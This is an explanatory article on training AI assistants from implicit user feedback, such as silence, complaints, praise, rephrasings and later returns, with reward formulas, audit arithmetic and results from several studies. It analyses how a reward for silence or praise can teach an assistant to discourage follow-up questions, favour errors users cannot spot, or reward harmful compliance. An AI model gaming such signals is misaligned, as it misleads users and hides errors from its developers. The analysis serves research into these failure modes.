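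| Source of conversations and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions of MT-Bench and hurt in all four on the longer ones of WildBench. This may be because WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. GPT-4 scored the answers for general quality, so the results don't show whether the answers became more or less accurate.

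Liu and colleagues also tried encouraging answers that had drawn praise and discouraging those that had drawn complaints. This raised Mistral's scores but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to between 21 and 24. Praise can be a poor guide to quality, since the researchers found users praising an assistant for complying with harmful requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further.

The two papers used different methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Peng and colleagues had a better labeller, removed unclear messages and trained a reward model that could score new answers. Liu and colleagues trained directly on the rewritten answers. Careful filtering probably matters, but neither team compared both methods on the same data.

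### Polite users and hidden failures

Even a clear message from a user can mislead. In Kongsilp's experiments, a shopping assistant for simulated customers trained nightly on the attempts that a separate classifier judged successful. The classifier saw the customer's request and reaction but not the result. When the assistant failed to buy anything, one customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and an early version of the classifier mistook this politeness for approval and gave the attempt the top score. In three of five runs, the assistant trained on such failures on the first night, and its score fell to 3 or below out of 100 and never recovered.

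Kongsilp then built a classifier that first decided whether the customer had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. In four of five runs, the assistant scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 it reached when trained on true outcomes. But clear approval was rare, so the assistant learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60, scores in those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp could not establish why.

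Reading a user's message more accurately can't reveal what the user doesn't know. In a second setting, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings or orders but could not see the database that recorded the result. The classifier read their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. All of these experiments used very small models, but a larger model would have no better evidence if the customer didn't know the outcome.

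Wang and colleagues' statistical method has the same limit. They try to correct for satisfied users who never react, rather than discarding silence. But their target is what users truly prefer, and someone who believes a wrong answer may truly prefer it.

### Telling repairs from further questions

A developer can also separate messages that try to fix an answer from those that build on it. Chugh and colleagues call the first kind refinements and propose treating them as failures and the second kind as successes. If an assistant gives the wrong opening date for the Suez Canal, "No, I meant when ships could use it" is a refinement, and "Who built it?" is a further question. Their technical disclosure, published in October 2025, describes a method for training on these labels, but its abstract reports no results.

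The split would remove one of the worst incentives in a reward for silence. Suppose an answer earns 1 point unless the user sends a refinement, so that both silence and further questions count as successes. If everyone who notices an error and writes back sends a refinement, then in the notation used earlier

expected reward = 1 − (1 − q) × d × (1 − g)

The formula no longer includes f, the share of users who ask for more, so an assistant would no longer gain by making users feel that there is nothing left to ask. With the earlier values, replacing a wrong answer with a right one would raise the expected reward by 0.14, compared with 0.08 under a reward for silence. But halving the error detection rate would still raise the reward as much as halving the number of errors.

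Amazon's work on Alexa shows how well learning from repairs can work when users can hear the mistake. For each possible replacement that Ponnusamy and colleagues found in customers' rephrasings, the system calculated

score = chance of getting from the original request to the replacement × chance that the replacement ends in success

If this score was higher than the original request's chance of success, the replacement became a candidate. The researchers had people check 5,679 of the resulting pairs and estimated that 93.4% were accurate. Replacements that improved the customer's experience outnumbered those that made it worse by 12 to 1.

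The system mistakenly learned to replace a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" with one for "Carter Four". The researchers think that errors like this arose when people couldn't get what they wanted, asked for something similar and then went quiet, so the log recorded their second choice as a success. To limit such errors, Amazon blocked replacements that did significantly worse than the original request and sent a sample of traffic to annotators every week.

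A correction that works can also remove the evidence that it is needed. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* gives the example of Alexa mishearing a request for the song "Team" as "play theme". Once the system started substituting the right song, customers no longer had to rephrase. "Play theme" then looked like a successful request in the logs, so the system dropped the substitution and the failures returned. The Amazon researchers addressed this by comparing cases with and without the substitution and using a separate model to judge the quality of each interaction. They report a relative reduction in defects of up to 31%.

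### Judging the outcome apart from the ending

A developer can also let the user end the conversation but have a separate judge score it. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* takes this approach with a simulated user, whose closing signal can mean either success or giving up. In the mathematics tests, a language model plays a student who reveals a problem gradually, and it is told that a less knowledgeable user may not notice incorrect statements. A second language model compares the assistant's final answer with the known solution and scores it 1 or 0.

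The method then divides this outcome among the assistant's replies. Another model estimates how much each reply contributed, and these estimates become weights that add up to 1:

reward for a reply = weight of the reply × outcome of the conversation

If the final answer is wrong, the outcome is 0 and every reply gets a reward of 0, however the student ended the chat. In one set of tests, the assistant solved 25.8% of the problems before training and 32.5% after. When the researchers gave every reply the full outcome instead of a share, it solved 29.1%.

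These results show that outcome scores can train an assistant in conversation. They don't show how much better this works than rewarding the closing signal, because the researchers didn't train a version on that signal. The method also needs a known solution to every problem, and companies rarely have one for real users' questions.

Kongsilp compared true outcomes with customers' reactions. In the shopping experiments, training on true outcomes raised the score from 13 to 62 within a week, and the score stayed near that level in the one run that lasted a year. In customer service, however, the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%, even though every conversation it learned from had succeeded. Most of those successes were airline requests, and the model got better at those but worse at retail and telephone support. Training on correctly scored conversations can therefore still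 lower overall performance if most of the examples come from easy tasks.

OpenAI combined signals from user behaviour with a check on accuracy in a commercial product. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model handled each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and "measured correctness".

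Switching to the reasoning model after a quick answer suggests that the router chose badly, much as rephrasing suggests a failed answer. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch, so the correctness measure has to detect that case. In its description, OpenAI doesn't explain how it measured correctness or how much weight it gave that measure. Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed the router for GPT-5's disappointing launch, but those complaints don't show whether the training signals were at fault.

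### Requiring a correct answer first

A developer could also keep the reward for silence but give it only when an answer passes a check for correctness, so that an answer that fails earns nothing, however well users react. Adding a second reward instead didn't stop Meta's chatbot from becoming somewhat less helpful as it earned more hearts, and Han and colleagues suggested a constraint on helpfulness as a remedy.

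The effect depends on how good the check is. Let c be the share of wrong answers it catches and e the share of right answers it rejects by mistake. Then

reward for a right answer = (1 − e) × (1 − f)

reward for a wrong answer = (1 − c) × [(1 − d) × (1 − f) + d × g]

In the earlier example, silence follows 70% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. If the check rejects 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.665 and a wrong one 0.124. The difference rises from 0.08 to 0.54.

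| Change | Reward for silence alone | Reward for silence after a check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.684 | 0.557 |
| The assistant makes half as many errors | 0.692 | 0.611 |
| Fewer satisfied users ask for more (f = 0.2) | 0.780 | 0.636 |

Halving the error rate now raises the reward by 0.054 instead of 0.008. Discouraging further questions still raises it more, by 0.079, so a developer would have to combine the threshold with another remedy, such as counting further questions as successes.

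The threshold also gives the assistant more reason to admit uncertainty, provided that "I don't know" passes the check. Suppose 30% of users stay silent after that answer. If silence alone were rewarded, guessing would always earn more reward. With the check, admitting ignorance earns more whenever the assistant's chance of being right is below about 33%.

Building the check is the hard part, though in customer support a developer can compare answers with written sources. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a reward for support agents that learn from human operators' replies. Operators may know things the agent can't look up, so the reward counts coverage of an operator's claim only if the researchers could verify that claim from sources available to the agent. The reward also checks the agent's claims against the evidence the agent retrieved. The paper cites earlier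 work showing that rewarding factual precision alone can make answers less detailed or less relevant, which is a reason to keep some measure of usefulness alongside the check.

For open questions, the check would probably be another AI model, which also makes mistakes. Training would then favour errors that both the users and the checking model miss. One precaution is to let the checking model abstain when it is uncertain. In one test, WildReward's scores differed clearly for about half the pairs of answers, and in those pairs it chose the better answer 87% of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest passing the less certain cases to stronger models, software tools or people.

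Zendesk's relevance check resembles a correctness threshold but is much less strict, and it helps Zendesk decide what counts as a resolution, not what to train on. None of the studies described here tested a correctness threshold in training on silent endings.

### Waiting for consequences

Some errors become apparent only after the conversation. Kongsilp proposes learning from what users do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. These actions are harder to confuse with politeness than words are, and they can reveal a failure that the customer couldn't see at the time. Kongsilp doesn't test the idea, but Cursor uses a similar signal when it measures whether its agent's edits stay in users' code.

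A factual answer may have no later event to record. A developer can ask users a week later whether an answer was correct, but those who never found the error will still say yes. Delayed outcomes are most useful for code, purchases and bookings, where the consequences reach the developer's systems.

### Auditing silent endings

To test whether silence is related to accuracy, a developer can have experts check a random sample of conversations that ended without a follow-up. If the experts find a wrong answer in 150 of 1,000 such conversations, a reward for silence would have reinforced a wrong answer 15% of the time. The developer also needs the error rate among all answers, because silence is related to accuracy only if the two rates differ.

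share of wrong answers that end in silence = error rate among silent endings × share of all answers that end in silence ÷ error rate among all answers

The table assumes that 70% of all answers end in silence.

| Error rate among all answers | Silence after right answers | Silence after wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 53% |
| 15% | 70% | 70% |
| 12% | 68% | 88% |

Suppose 15% of the answers that users don't reply to are wrong. If 20% of all answers are wrong, silence is some evidence that an answer is right. If 15% of all answers are wrong, silence carries no information about accuracy, and rewarding it would improve accuracy no more than rewarding answers at random. If 12% of all answers are wrong, silence is some evidence that an answer is wrong, and rewarding it would favour errors.

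The last case can happen, as Kongsilp found by comparing the approval the classifier detected in 292 conversations with their true outcomes before training the customer-service agent. In retail, the classifier detected approval after 50% of completed tasks and 6% of failed ones. For airline requests, it detected approval after 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones. One likely reason is that the right response to some airline requests was a refusal, which customers were unlikely to welcome. These customers expressed approval in words rather than by falling silent, but an audit of silence could find the same pattern.

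Sampling error matters when the difference is small. With 150 errors in 1,000 silent endings, the true rate could plausibly be between about 13% and 17%. Comparing silent endings with answers that drew a follow-up takes fewer checked answers than comparing them with all answers, because the full set consists mostly of silent endings. In the earlier worked example, the error rate is 18% among silent endings, 20% among all answers and 24% among those with a follow-up. Detecting the difference between silent endings and all answers would take about 6,900 checked answers in each group, but only about 740 in each group if silent endings are compared with followed-up answers instead.

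An audit also has to compare similar questions. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with 5% of answers wrong and 90% ending in silence. The other half are hard, with 35% wrong and 45% ending in silence. Within each half, right and wrong answers are equally likely to end in silence. Yet an audit that pooled all the questions would find errors in 15% of silent endings and 20% of all answers, so silence would seem to indicate accuracy. The difference would arise only because hard questions lead to both more errors and more follow-ups. This matters because training often compares several answers to the same question, and silence would not help identify the accurate ones.

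Audit results can also be used in training. Suppose a developer gives every silent ending 1 point, audits one in a hundred at random and deducts 100 points for each error found. If the auditors make no mistakes, a silent ending earns 1 point on average after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, just as if they had checked every conversation. But the reward is very noisy, since 99 out of 100 wrong answers that end silently still earn a point and the other one loses 99. Training a reward model on the audited answers would reduce the noise, but the model would have to predict errors in answers that nobody had checked.

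This use of audits is an untested proposal. Amazon's weekly annotation of Alexa traffic shows that regular sampling is practical, although it covered traffic in general rather than only silent endings. Checking whether Alexa played the right song is also much easier than checking medical or legal advice. Auditors who judge such advice by how convincing it sounds would miss the same errors that users miss, so they need reliable sources and time to consult them.
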